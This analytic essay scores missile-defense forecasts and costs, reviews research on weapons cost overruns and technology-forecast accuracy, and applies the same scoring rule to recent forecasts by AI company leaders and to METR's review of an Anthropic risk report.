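The most serious gap in the tests is their treatment of decoys. The kill vehicle compares the objects it detects with stored descriptions of how each should look. When tests have included decoys, the decoys have been much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers have programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) pointed out that in a real attack the enemy would control how the objects looked. It could release dozens of balloons and disguise the warhead, and the defense could not expect to have the information needed to tell them apart.

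The Union of Concerned Scientists has long criticized the program, and one of its physicists, Laura Grego, co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, so the two sources are not fully independent. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs GMD, answered the physicists by citing recent successes in "operationally realistic scenarios", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But the Pentagon's own office for operational testing, DOT&E, sides with the critics on realism. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from its report on fiscal 2025, says that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than to be realistic, and that tests have included too little variety in countermeasures and attack size.

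The agency has reasons to prefer easy tests. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a public failure would weaken the "credible message" that the agency says testing sends about its ability to defeat missiles.

Commanders plan to make up for unreliable interceptors by firing several at each target. If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of success and the failures are independent, four interceptors have a 1 − 0.45⁴, or 96 percent, chance of at least one hit. But if all four fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or a good decoy, the extra shots add nothing. Firing four at each object would also use up 44 interceptors after 11 objects, and ten single-warhead missiles that each released one convincing decoy would present 20.

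The agency's test schedule is a forecast that is easy to score. From fiscal 2010 through 2019, the agency conducted 37 percent of its planned flight tests in the year planned. GAO counted a test again each time it slipped into another year, so the share of tests the agency never ran is smaller than this suggests. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2023) reported that in fiscal 2022 the agency carried out six of nine planned flight tests, three of nine ground tests and two of seven cybersecurity tests. These plans extended only a year ahead and covered work that the agency controlled.

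### What the United States built and what it cost

In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty that limited missile defenses and ordered a system by 2004. The Pentagon met the deadline by exempting GMD from its usual rule that a weapon must fly successfully before the government buys it, and by using designs that in many cases existed only as prototypes. Most of the interceptors went into service before their design had passed an intercept test. A later test revealed a flaw in the second type of kill vehicle, and repairing the ones already in service added $186 million to the cost.

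The system now has 40 interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska, and four at Vandenberg in California, each costing about $70 million. It is meant to stop a limited attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. DOT&E says GMD has shown it can defend the country against a "small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures when all its sensors are available. The American Physical Society thinks it cannot be relied on against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. These assessments differ less than they seem to, and neither describes a defense against Russia or China.

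In 2018, GAO estimated the cost of GMD at $67 billion in 2017 dollars. Later plans for expansion and a new interceptor would bring it to around $90 billion, according to the American Physical Society. SDIO's price for GPALS, adjusted for consumer prices, is also about $90 billion in 2020 dollars, and that plan included 1,750 interceptors. The comparison is rough because GMD's cost covers decades of operation, but GMD has bought or will buy fewer than 100 interceptors for a similar sum.

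The Redesigned Kill Vehicle was supposed to fix GMD's reliability problems, but it became the clearest case of cost growth in the program. In 2015 the Missile Defense Agency estimated that development and the first eight vehicles would cost $0.87 billion and take 6.5 years. By 2019 the estimate was $2.91 billion and 10.75 years. The agency had raised the first batch from eight vehicles to 20, but 20 vehicles would have cost only $1.11 billion under the original plan, so the cost grew by more than 160 percent even after adjusting for the larger batch.

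The main problem was that the vehicle used commercial parts, along with components from another interceptor, the SM-3. The agency chose them because they seemed mature and cheap. Specialists from Johns Hopkins University had warned about the parts in 2010, and the agency waived the relevant requirements in 2015 because a redesign would have been too slow and expensive. The Pentagon canceled the vehicle in August 2019 after spending $1.21 billion.

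Its replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, will carry several kill vehicles on each rocket. In April 2024 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the interceptor, which it expects to field from 2028. It estimates a lifetime cost of $18 billion for 31 interceptors, ten of them for testing, or about $580 million each. The agency has learned from the cancellation and plans to test critical parts earlier and complete two intercept tests before starting production. But in June 2024 GAO found that the agency had not addressed significant risks, and Defense Daily's *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk* (2024) reported that GAO considered the schedule overly optimistic.

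The government spent roughly $250 billion on missile defense from 1985 through fiscal 2022, before adjusting for inflation, which would raise the total. SDI accounts for more than $30 billion, and the Missile Defense Agency's programs for more than $194 billion from 2002 onward. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization received roughly $3 billion to $5 billion a year in between. Budgets have since run at about $10 billion a year or more. The American Physical Society's estimate of $400 billion in 2020 dollars covers more than 65 years, so it includes programs that ended long before SDI.

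Supporters do not claim that this money bought what Reagan described. Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says that the United States stopped far short of SDI's goal because successive administrations and Congresses gave it inconsistent priority and funding. That plausibly explains why no interceptors were put in orbit, since the Clinton administration withdrew their funding. It explains much less about GMD, which had a presidential deadline, ample funding and freedom from the usual rules, and still has not shown that it can pick out a warhead among good decoys.

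### Where hit-to-kill works

The sponsors were right that one missile could reliably hit another, which many critics doubted in the 1980s. The newer PAC-3 version of Patriot, the Army's THAAD system and the Navy's SM-3 interceptor, which Aegis warships carry, all destroy missiles by collision. DOT&E judges that the shorter-range systems can defend against a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles and against realistic volleys of short-range ones.

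Of the other systems, SM-3 has come closest to doing what GMD was designed to do. The newest model failed a test in January 2018, then succeeded twice later that year after engineers corrected the fault. In November 2020 it destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. Although the conditions were highly favorable, the ship had to move to a better position before it fired.

Shorter-range missiles are slower, which makes them easier to hit. THAAD and Patriot can also intercept inside the atmosphere, where the air strips away light decoys. SM-3 lacks this advantage because it intercepts in space, as GMD does. Partial defense is also more useful against conventional missiles, since stopping half of a volley prevents roughly half the damage, whereas one nuclear warhead that gets through can destroy a city.

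These systems have now seen a good deal of combat. Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal 2024 and 2025. THAAD helped defend Israel against missiles from Iran and the Houthi movement in Yemen, and DOT&E says it demonstrated its capability there. Patriot has defended Ukraine against Russian missiles and showed "some capability" against an Iranian volley fired at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in 2025.

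Nobody outside the governments involved can say with confidence how often the interceptors hit. The public report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, gives no interception rates and says the office does not have access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance. More than thirty years after Patriot was used in the Gulf War, the office still cannot check the Army's record with it.

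Estimates from public data vary widely. In October 2025 the Financial Times used Ukrainian air force figures, compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, to calculate that Ukraine had intercepted 37 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles in August and 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently changed its missiles' flight paths to make them harder to hit. These figures do not measure Patriot's reliability directly, because they include missiles aimed at places that no Patriot protected and depend on the defender's own counts.

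An interception rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. If an attacker launches 100 missiles, 40 head for defended areas and the defense destroys 30 of those, the rate is 30 percent of the missiles launched but 75 percent of those the defense could have engaged. Either figure can be correct, and an interested party will tend to quote the one that suits it.

### The main forecasts and their outcomes

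The table lists the main forecasts in order, with costs in the terms each forecaster used. It includes the physicists' 1987 forecast for comparison.

| Forecaster and date | What was promised | By when | At what cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Reagan, 1983 | A defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete | Perhaps not before 2000; "probably decades" | None given | No such defense exists. He set no firm date. |
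| Fletcher panel, 1984 | A decision on developing a full system | Early 1990s, if research ran at full speed | Administration plan of nearly $26 billion for six years of research | Not scorable, because full funding never came |
| Edward Teller, 1984 | Proof in principle of a far brighter X-ray laser | Within a few years, with moderate support and luck | None given | Not achieved. Testing ended in 1992, after the program had spent about $1.8 billion. |
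| American Physical Society, 1987 | No substantial role for beam weapons in missile defense | Before 2000 | None given | Correct |
| SDIO, 1987 to 1990 | Phase I, to disrupt a massive Soviet attack | Presidential decision by 1993 | $75.6 billion to $145.7 billion, later $55.3 billion (1988 dollars) | Missed. GPALS replaced it in 1991. |
| SDIO, 1991 to 1992 | GPALS, to stop up to about 200 warheads | First site in 1997, most of the rest around 2000 | $41 billion (1988 dollars) | Never built as planned. A much smaller ground-based system arrived in 2004. |
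| Defense Department, 1992 | An improved Patriot | Mid-1990s | Not compared here | Met on revised terms: the Army began fielding PAC-3 in 2001 |
| Clinton administration, 1996 to 1997 | A small national missile defense | 2003, if the technology was ready | Not compared here | First interceptors in 2004 |
| George W. Bush administration, 2002 | A defense against a few missiles from countries such as North Korea | 2004 | Now expected to reach about $90 billion | Date met. The interceptors have hit in 11 of 20 tests, and none of the tests included realistic decoys. |
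| Missile Defense Agency, 2015 | Redesigned Kill Vehicle | 6.5 years | $0.87 billion | Canceled in 2019 after $1.21 billion |
| Pentagon, 2021 to 2024 | Next Generation Interceptor | From 2028 | $18 billion | Open |
| President Trump, 2025 | Golden Dome, to defend the whole country | Three years | $175 billion | Officials now expect to finish in 2035 for $185 billion |

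## Why sponsors' forecasts are too optimistic, and by how much

Most missile-defense forecasts missed on cost, date or capability. A dozen forecasts from one field cannot show whether their sponsors were unusually optimistic, but researchers have compared early estimates with results for many other weapons, and the gaps look similar.

### Weapons of the 1950s

In 1959, the RAND analysts Marshall and Meckling examined 22 American aircraft and missiles for *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). They divided the latest available estimate of each one's average production cost by the earliest. A factor of 1 means that the estimate did not change, and a factor of 3 means that it tripled.

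Costs rose by an average factor of 6.5, largely because the cost of one missile rose almost 58-fold. Without that missile the average was 4.1. Both figures overstate the error, partly because of general inflation but more because the military usually bought fewer units than planned, and each unit costs more in a short production run. The military often bought fewer because the price had gone up. Two analysts separately adjusted for both effects and got average factors of 3.2 and 2.4. Marshall and Meckling described these as increases of 240 to 300 percent, but a factor of 2.4 is an increase of 140 percent, so the range should be 140 to 220 percent.

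The averages depended heavily on how new the technology was:

| Group | Systems | Average cost factor (first analyst) | Average cost factor (second analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo and tanker aircraft | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fighters | 9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Bombers | 3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Missiles | 6 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Small technical advance | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium technical advance | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large technical advance | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

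Technical experts sorted the programs into small, medium and large advances when much of the cost history already existed, so knowing which programs had gone badly may have influenced them. The aircraft and missile categories don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

A typical program did much better than the average. By either analyst's figures, half of the 22 systems ended up at no more than about one and a half times their early estimate. A few very large overruns, mostly on missiles, raised the average.

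Phase I of SDI would have been a large technical advance by almost any standard. Multiplying its October 1988 price of $69.1 billion by factors of 3.4 to 5.0 gives about $235 billion to $345 billion. This estimate is rough because the price covered development and launches as well as production. Marshall and Meckling also expected the next generation of missiles to do better than the first. The Redesigned Kill Vehicle fits their data well, with a cost factor of 2.6 after adjusting for quantity and a schedule factor of about 1.7.

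Marshall and Meckling had dates for ten of the systems. On average, these entered service two years late and took 1.5 times as long as predicted. The worst was five years late and took 2.5 times as long. SDIO could blame Congress for its delays, but none of these ten programs had received less money than planned.

### The Pentagon's programs today

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs, which are expected to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of the 72 major programs with cost data, 46 became more expensive over the past year, 16 became cheaper and 10 did not change. The combined cost of the major programs that GAO had also assessed a year earlier rose by $51.8 billion, or roughly 2 percent.

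That is small compared with the 1950s figures, but it covers only one year, while Marshall and Meckling's factors cover most of a program's life. In 2009 GAO found that major programs were $296 billion above their original estimates, according to Emelie Rutherford of Defense Daily. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) put the cost of the Sentinel nuclear missile at more than $129 billion, about 37 percent above its first estimate, with most of the work still ahead. The F-35 fighter finished its original development program more than a decade late and $250 billion over plan.

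Changes in total cost also mix forecasting errors with decisions to buy more or less. Between 2018 and 2019 the estimates for 85 major programs grew by $64 billion, or 4 percent, mainly because the Pentagon decided to buy more of some weapons, according to HSToday's *DOD's Drive to Deliver Capabilities Faster Increases Importance of Program Knowledge*. Conversely, when the Army canceled its M-10 Booker armored vehicle after more than seven years of work, the program's cost fell by 62 percent, which would count as a large saving if only the total were scored.

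The 43 major programs that have reached a first usable capability took 132 months on average. The 17 that have not yet reached it but have a public date are scheduled to take an average of 149. GAO thinks even the longer figure is probably too low. Of 32 programs it examined closely, only two had officially moved their date by more than a year, but eight others had postponed the tests or production decisions that come before it without changing the date. The average also omits six programs that are still working out a new date. It leaves out terminated programs too, such as a control system for GPS satellites that the Space Force ended in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

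New technology still causes much of the trouble. The Pentagon has a fast route for weapons it wants within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven of the eight have not finished maturing their technologies. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with proven technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

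### How technology forecasts in general have done

Many technology forecasters are not trying to sell a particular project. If they are as optimistic as weapons sponsors, self-interest is probably not the main cause of the sponsors' optimism.

Several studies have scored old forecasts of this kind. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that, among Americans who made predictions, technical experts did little better than anyone else. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used similar methods on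 forecasts of ten years or more by organizations such as the United Nations and NASA. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions of what armies would have by 2020, taken from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Americans' predictions from 1890 to 1940 | The prediction had come true or was coming true | Less than half |
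| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Less than half; about 80 percent for computers and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | The event came within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the date | 38 to 39 percent up to ten years ahead; 14 percent beyond that |
| Mullins | 423 on all subjects, 128 of them on technology | Same as Fye and colleagues | 37 percent for technology |
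| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | Someone, anywhere, had a fully tested system, had it on sale or was using it, even experimentally | 76 percent on average, with partial credit |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the definition of success. Under the 30 percent rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, so a technology that arrives in 1996 counts as a failure. Kott and Perconti had no such window and gave partial credit. They also ignored price and quantity, so a single working system in one country was enough.

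Kott and Perconti excluded publications with no clear date, vague statements, naval and air systems, and anything to do with nuclear weapons or strategy. A forecast like Reagan's would therefore never have reached their judges, although one about defense against shorter-range missiles did. They were harsh on conditional forecasts. When a forecaster wrote that a weapon was possible by 2020 if research went well, they deleted the condition and had the judges score the claim without it. The judges were ten senior Army scientists. Kott and Perconti, who held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, concluded that such forecasts can help managers choose long-term research, a conclusion that favors laboratories like their own.

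Many forecasts also go unscored because nobody can establish what happened. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts. In an earlier Pentagon study, Mullins extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed several of these studies for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, found serious limitations in all of them. For instance, old forecasts are often too vague to judge and seldom state how confident the forecaster was. Kott and Perconti add that nobody counted the important technologies that forecasters failed to predict.

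In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, succeeding 49 percent of the time. Expert opinion succeeded 17 percent of the time, below the 21 percent expected from a random guess. Mullins reported that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test showed only that the experts were not clearly worse. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single exercise published in 1964. A stake in the subject did not always make forecasts less accurate. In one 1970s document, NASA used numerical trends to forecast space technology, and 19 of the 28 forecasts that Mullins checked succeeded.

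Forecasts about computing and information did well in several studies. Albright found that 80 percent of them were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's data, average accuracy was 87 percent for sensing, networks and electronic warfare, and 65 percent for weapons, vehicles and armor. Albright suggested that forecasters had a trend to follow because the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967. This is a point in favor of AI developers, whose forecasts also rely on measured trends in computing, while sponsors of orbiting interceptors had no comparable trend.

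### What could make the errors lean one way

Marshall and Meckling pointed out that uncertainty alone would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates. Something else has to explain why weapons estimates lean so strongly toward low costs and early dates.

People may simply be too hopeful. Kahneman's curriculum team had no contract to win, yet it took at least three times as long as it had expected. But if people were always too hopeful about technology, the dates in general forecasts would tend to be too early. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that they were too late about as often.

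That finding is weaker than it looks because Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that happened, and could do so for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. A forecast of a moon colony by 2000, for example, was extremely optimistic, but it is left out of the average because there is still no moon colony. General forecasters may therefore be more optimistic than these studies suggest, though probably less optimistic than weapons sponsors.

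Some sponsors may know that their cost estimates are too low. Flyvbjerg uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for planners deliberately understating costs and overstating benefits to get a project approved. Sponsors certainly have a motive to do this. Marshall and Meckling wrote that contractors wanted the military to accept their proposals, and the military wanted support from the Defense Department and Congress. GAO describes a similar pressure today, with officials hurrying to commit money before another program can take it and measuring success by how much they have spent.

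But a motive to exaggerate does not prove that a sponsor lied. The best evidence would be a private estimate that was less hopeful than the public one. Livermore's files on the X-ray laser come close, because Roy Woodruff's internal draft was blunter than the version he sent to the Energy Department. Few programs leave such clear records, and without them an outsider can't reliably tell whether a sponsor lied or believed its own forecast.

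The makers of the cargo planes also wanted contracts, yet their cost estimates were only about 20 percent too low. Buyers could compare those planes with commercial aircraft and would have noticed an implausible price. Contractors may be able to understate costs by a lot only when the true cost is uncertain, which would help explain why errors grew with technical novelty.

Sponsors may also be careless about a forecast because nothing happens to them when it fails. Marshall and Meckling's data allow a partial test of this. Most of the 22 systems fell somewhat short of their promised performance, but by much less than they missed on cost or date. The same companies made all three kinds of forecast, but the military punished poor performance more severely than overruns or delays. Many contracts also reimbursed a company's costs, so the company lost very little money if its estimate was too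 low.

The performance forecasts were not necessarily more honest. When a design ran into trouble, the contractor could spend more money and time until the weapon performed roughly as promised. Sponsors tend to keep whichever promise would hurt most to break. With Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the Pentagon put the president's 2004 deadline ahead of testing.

Penalties work only if someone enforces them. GAO found that the F-35 program had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, under rules that let the contractor collect some of the money for deliveries up to 60 days late. A vague forecast avoids penalties. Marshall and Meckling complained about the phrase "technically feasible" because almost any weapon that obeys the laws of physics is feasible at some cost and some date. Livermore's director defended Edward Teller's letters on much the same ground.

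### How honest bids can still be too low

Even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased, the buyer's choice among them can produce a biased result.

Suppose five companies bid for a contract that will cost 100. Each makes an honest estimate, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. Any one bid is as likely to be too high as too low, and the average of all five is about right. But the government picks the lowest bid, which is at or above the true cost only if all five are. The chance of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

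The average size of the error follows from a standard result:

expected lowest bid = true cost − d × standard deviation,

where d depends only on the number of bidders and is about 1.16 for five. The expected winning bid is 100 − 1.16 × 20, or about 77. A contract signed at 77 that ends up costing 100 has overrun by 30 percent, and it looks as though the winner was too optimistic or dishonest. Economists call this the winner's curse.

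The effect grows with competition. The lowest bid averages about 89 with two bidders and about 69 with ten. The effect grows even faster with uncertainty. With five bidders, the winning bid averages about 94 if the standard deviation is 5, as it might be for a familiar product. If the standard deviation is 40, the winning bid averages about 53, and the actual cost is nearly twice that.

Selection therefore predicts the pattern in the 1950s data, where overruns grew with the size of the technical advance. Small advances had an average overrun factor of about 1.35. Selection among five honest bidders would produce that factor if their estimates had a standard deviation of about 22 percent of the true cost, which is plausible. The factors of 3.4 to 5.0 for large advances would require a standard deviation of 61 to 69 percent. Engineers who disagreed that much would be close to guessing, and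 a normal distribution that wide would include some negative bids. Selection probably explains much of the error for ordinary weapons but only part of it for the most ambitious ones.

The real process may have more than one round of selection, though. A company picks its most promising design, a military service picks among companies, and Congress picks among services. SDIO's switch to Brilliant Pebbles, the design with the lower cost estimate, was another round. Buyers who choose the highest promised performance tend to overestimate performance for the same reason. If five honest engineers estimate a true performance of 100 with the same errors, the highest estimate averages about 123.

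A buyer who kept every bid could test whether selection alone explains why the winning bid was too low. If it does, the average of all the bids should be close to the final cost. If the bidders were also too hopeful or were shading their prices, the losing bids should be too low as well.

An honest bidder who understands the problem can raise its price to allow for it, but will then tend to lose to a competitor that does not. The buyer can correct for it more easily, by adding d times the standard deviation to the winning bid. That requires a good estimate of how uncertain the bids are, which is hardest to make for new technologies.

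### Whether independent cost offices do better

An independent cost office has no contract to win, so it has little reason to understate costs. It also avoids the winner's curse if it makes its own estimate instead of adopting the lowest one. But if it prices the sponsor's design, it can still repeat the sponsor's most important mistake.

Marshall and Meckling believed that engineers could price a fixed design fairly well and that most of the error came from later changes, as when a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds ended up weighing a ton, or a program that planned 15 test articles needed 45. An office that checks the arithmetic on the original design will miss those changes unless it adds an allowance for them.

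The reviews of SDI made small allowances for optimism compared with the cost growth of earlier weapons. The Air Force's correction for optimism raised the cost estimate for the Space-Based Interceptor by 23 percent, and GAO found errors and optimistic assumptions in Phase I as a whole that came to about 10 percent of its price. The costs of past weapons with large technical advances had risen by 240 to 400 percent. Both reviews corrected in the direction that history suggested, but probably by much too little, though nobody can check because the system was never finished.

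The alternative is to price the promised capability, whatever design eventually delivers it. Marshall and Meckling recommended this because a government deciding whether to start a program wants to know what it will cost to reach a given level of performance by a given date. The Congressional Budget Office did something similar with Golden Dome. The disadvantage is that the sponsor can reply, as General Guetlein did, that it is building something else. Marshall and Meckling had described a similar excuse from estimators, who say they priced a different program when their figures prove too low.

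They also wanted every estimate to state its likely bias and its likely spread, which matters as much as the bias. In the second analyst's figures, the ten weapons with large technical advances had cost factors from 0.8 to 7.0, with an average of 3.4. A buyer who had multiplied every early estimate by 3.4 would have been right about the group as a whole, but would have set aside more than four times what the weapon with the lowest factor needed and less than half what the one with the highest factor needed.

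## How AI developers' own forecasts have turned out

AI developers, like the sponsors of new weapons, have a new technology to sell. They have made many forecasts with deadlines, and the ones whose deadlines have passed can be scored by the same rule as the missile-defense forecasts.

### What developers gain from being believed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Its seven founders would together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so they could sell stock to the public and stay in charge. Investors were hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

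Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue from July through September was $17 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can honor them comfortably only if sales keep growing fast. Lenders and shareholders have to believe that its next models will be much more useful than the current ones.

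OpenAI is in a similar position. In 2026 it raised $122 billion, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history, and it has promised roughly $600 billion for data centers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI signed its computing deals expecting its revenue to eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle are counting on those deals, so they also have a stake in OpenAI's forecasts.

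Forecasts can also influence policy. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, because their models were doing a growing share of the work of developing new models. It is hard to say whether Anthropic stood to gain from this. A warning makes its product sound powerful, and new rules may burden smaller rivals more, but a slowdown could also reduce its sales.

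The penalty for being wrong depends on where the forecast appears. An executive who misses a date he gave in an interview loses little. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a stock-listing document, and a company that misses the projections it showed investors will have more trouble raising its next round of funding. Marshall and Meckling found a similar link between penalties and accuracy among weapons contractors.

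### Ninety percent of the code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that within "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90% of the code". He added that in 12 months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code". The first deadline passed in September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. AI might write 90 percent of the lines at one company but a much smaller share across the economy. It might also write most of the lines that programmers try out but a smaller share of the lines that reach a finished product. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly roundup on the LessWrong forum, scores the forecast as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects line counts as a measure.

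Soon after the first deadline, reporters at The Information asked Anthropic's Claude to grade Amodei's forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Drawing on industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but better evidence also suggested that the forecast had missed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably assumes that Amodei meant only Anthropic's code, and still doubts that the forecast had come true seven months after he made it. That October Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told NPR that "most code is written by Claude Code" but would not give a percentage, according to Michigan Public (2025).

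By January 2026 Cherny was willing to write that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported. Another Fortune (2026) article said Amodei had been largely right about his own company, but put the share of AI-generated code at 20 to 40 percent in most other businesses. It also gave his deadline as "six to nine months", three months later than the one he set, which is a good reason to score forecasts from their original wording.

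The technology writer John Gruber saved the forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that AI might well have been writing 90 percent of all new lines of code by March 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That wording is more careful than what Cherny, also of Anthropic, had used seven months earlier, but people tend to be more cautious in a risk report than on social media.

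The forecast was wrong as originally stated, though at Anthropic it came true a few months late. At other companies, the models could probably have written much more of the code than they were allowed to, so Amodei was more accurate about what the technology could do than about how quickly people would use it.

He has since made a more ambitious forecast. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work, which includes deciding what to build and checking that it works. The twelve months end in January 2027.

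### Agents and the research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* that the first AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". The first half came true. For example, Anthropic made Claude Code generally available that May, and programmers quickly adopted it.

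The second half of Altman's forecast, that AI agents might materially change companies' output in 2025, probably did not come true. Many of the software engineers NPR interviewed in October 2025 found AI good for small, disposable tools but had seen no lasting gain in their own efficiency. Some complained about untangling AI code that colleagues had handed them. If output had not clearly risen in software, where agents were most advanced, it is unlikely to have risen materially in other industries. Altman wrote only that the change "may" happen, however, so it is hard to call him wrong.

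In October 2025 Altman gave firmer targets. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he warned that the company "may totally fail at this goal". In September 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal.

"Intern" is a vague term, but OpenAI later published figures that make the claim easier to judge. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. This record roughly fits the word "intern", which implies someone who is useful but needs supervision, so on a fair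 reading OpenAI met its goal on time.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast in 2025 that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. This looks about right for software, since models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Research seems to be harder for them, judging by OpenAI's figures.

### Superintelligence and mathematics

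Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* scores this as mostly false, though it notes that models were far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. In 2025 Musk made a stronger prediction, that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure".

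Musk's second forecast is almost certainly a miss as well. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in November the nonprofit evaluator METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. A fair score has to count each forecast separately, because someone who says "next year" every year will eventually be right.

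OpenAI, by contrast, forecast too little progress. Late in 2025 it wrote "we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026, and said it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is extremely hard. It also proved L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, described both results in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

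On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the proofs were more than very small discoveries. OpenAI's forecast for 2028 came true more than a year early, and it concerned work that OpenAI knew better than any outsider did.

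One forecast that looked far-fetched in 2024 turned out to be nearly right. The AI researcher Aidan McLau put a 60 percent chance on "an o-series model", one of OpenAI's reasoning models, solving a millennium prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven millennium problems in 2000. No model solved one in 2025, but in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

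McLau's predicted date was about 11 months too early, which counts as a failure under the 30 percent rule in Fye's study. Even if he had made the forecast on the first day of 2024, the rule would have allowed an error of only about seven months. But a reader who dismissed the forecast as hype in 2024 would have been further from the truth than one who believed it.

McLau gave a probability, 60 percent, which is also worth copying. A forecaster who gives that figure should be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgment. Musk said "for sure," which left no room for error.

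### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Developers also make claims about current matters, such as how fast their research is going, that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and in 2026 it let METR review parts of the reports.

The first review covered Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It judged the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed.

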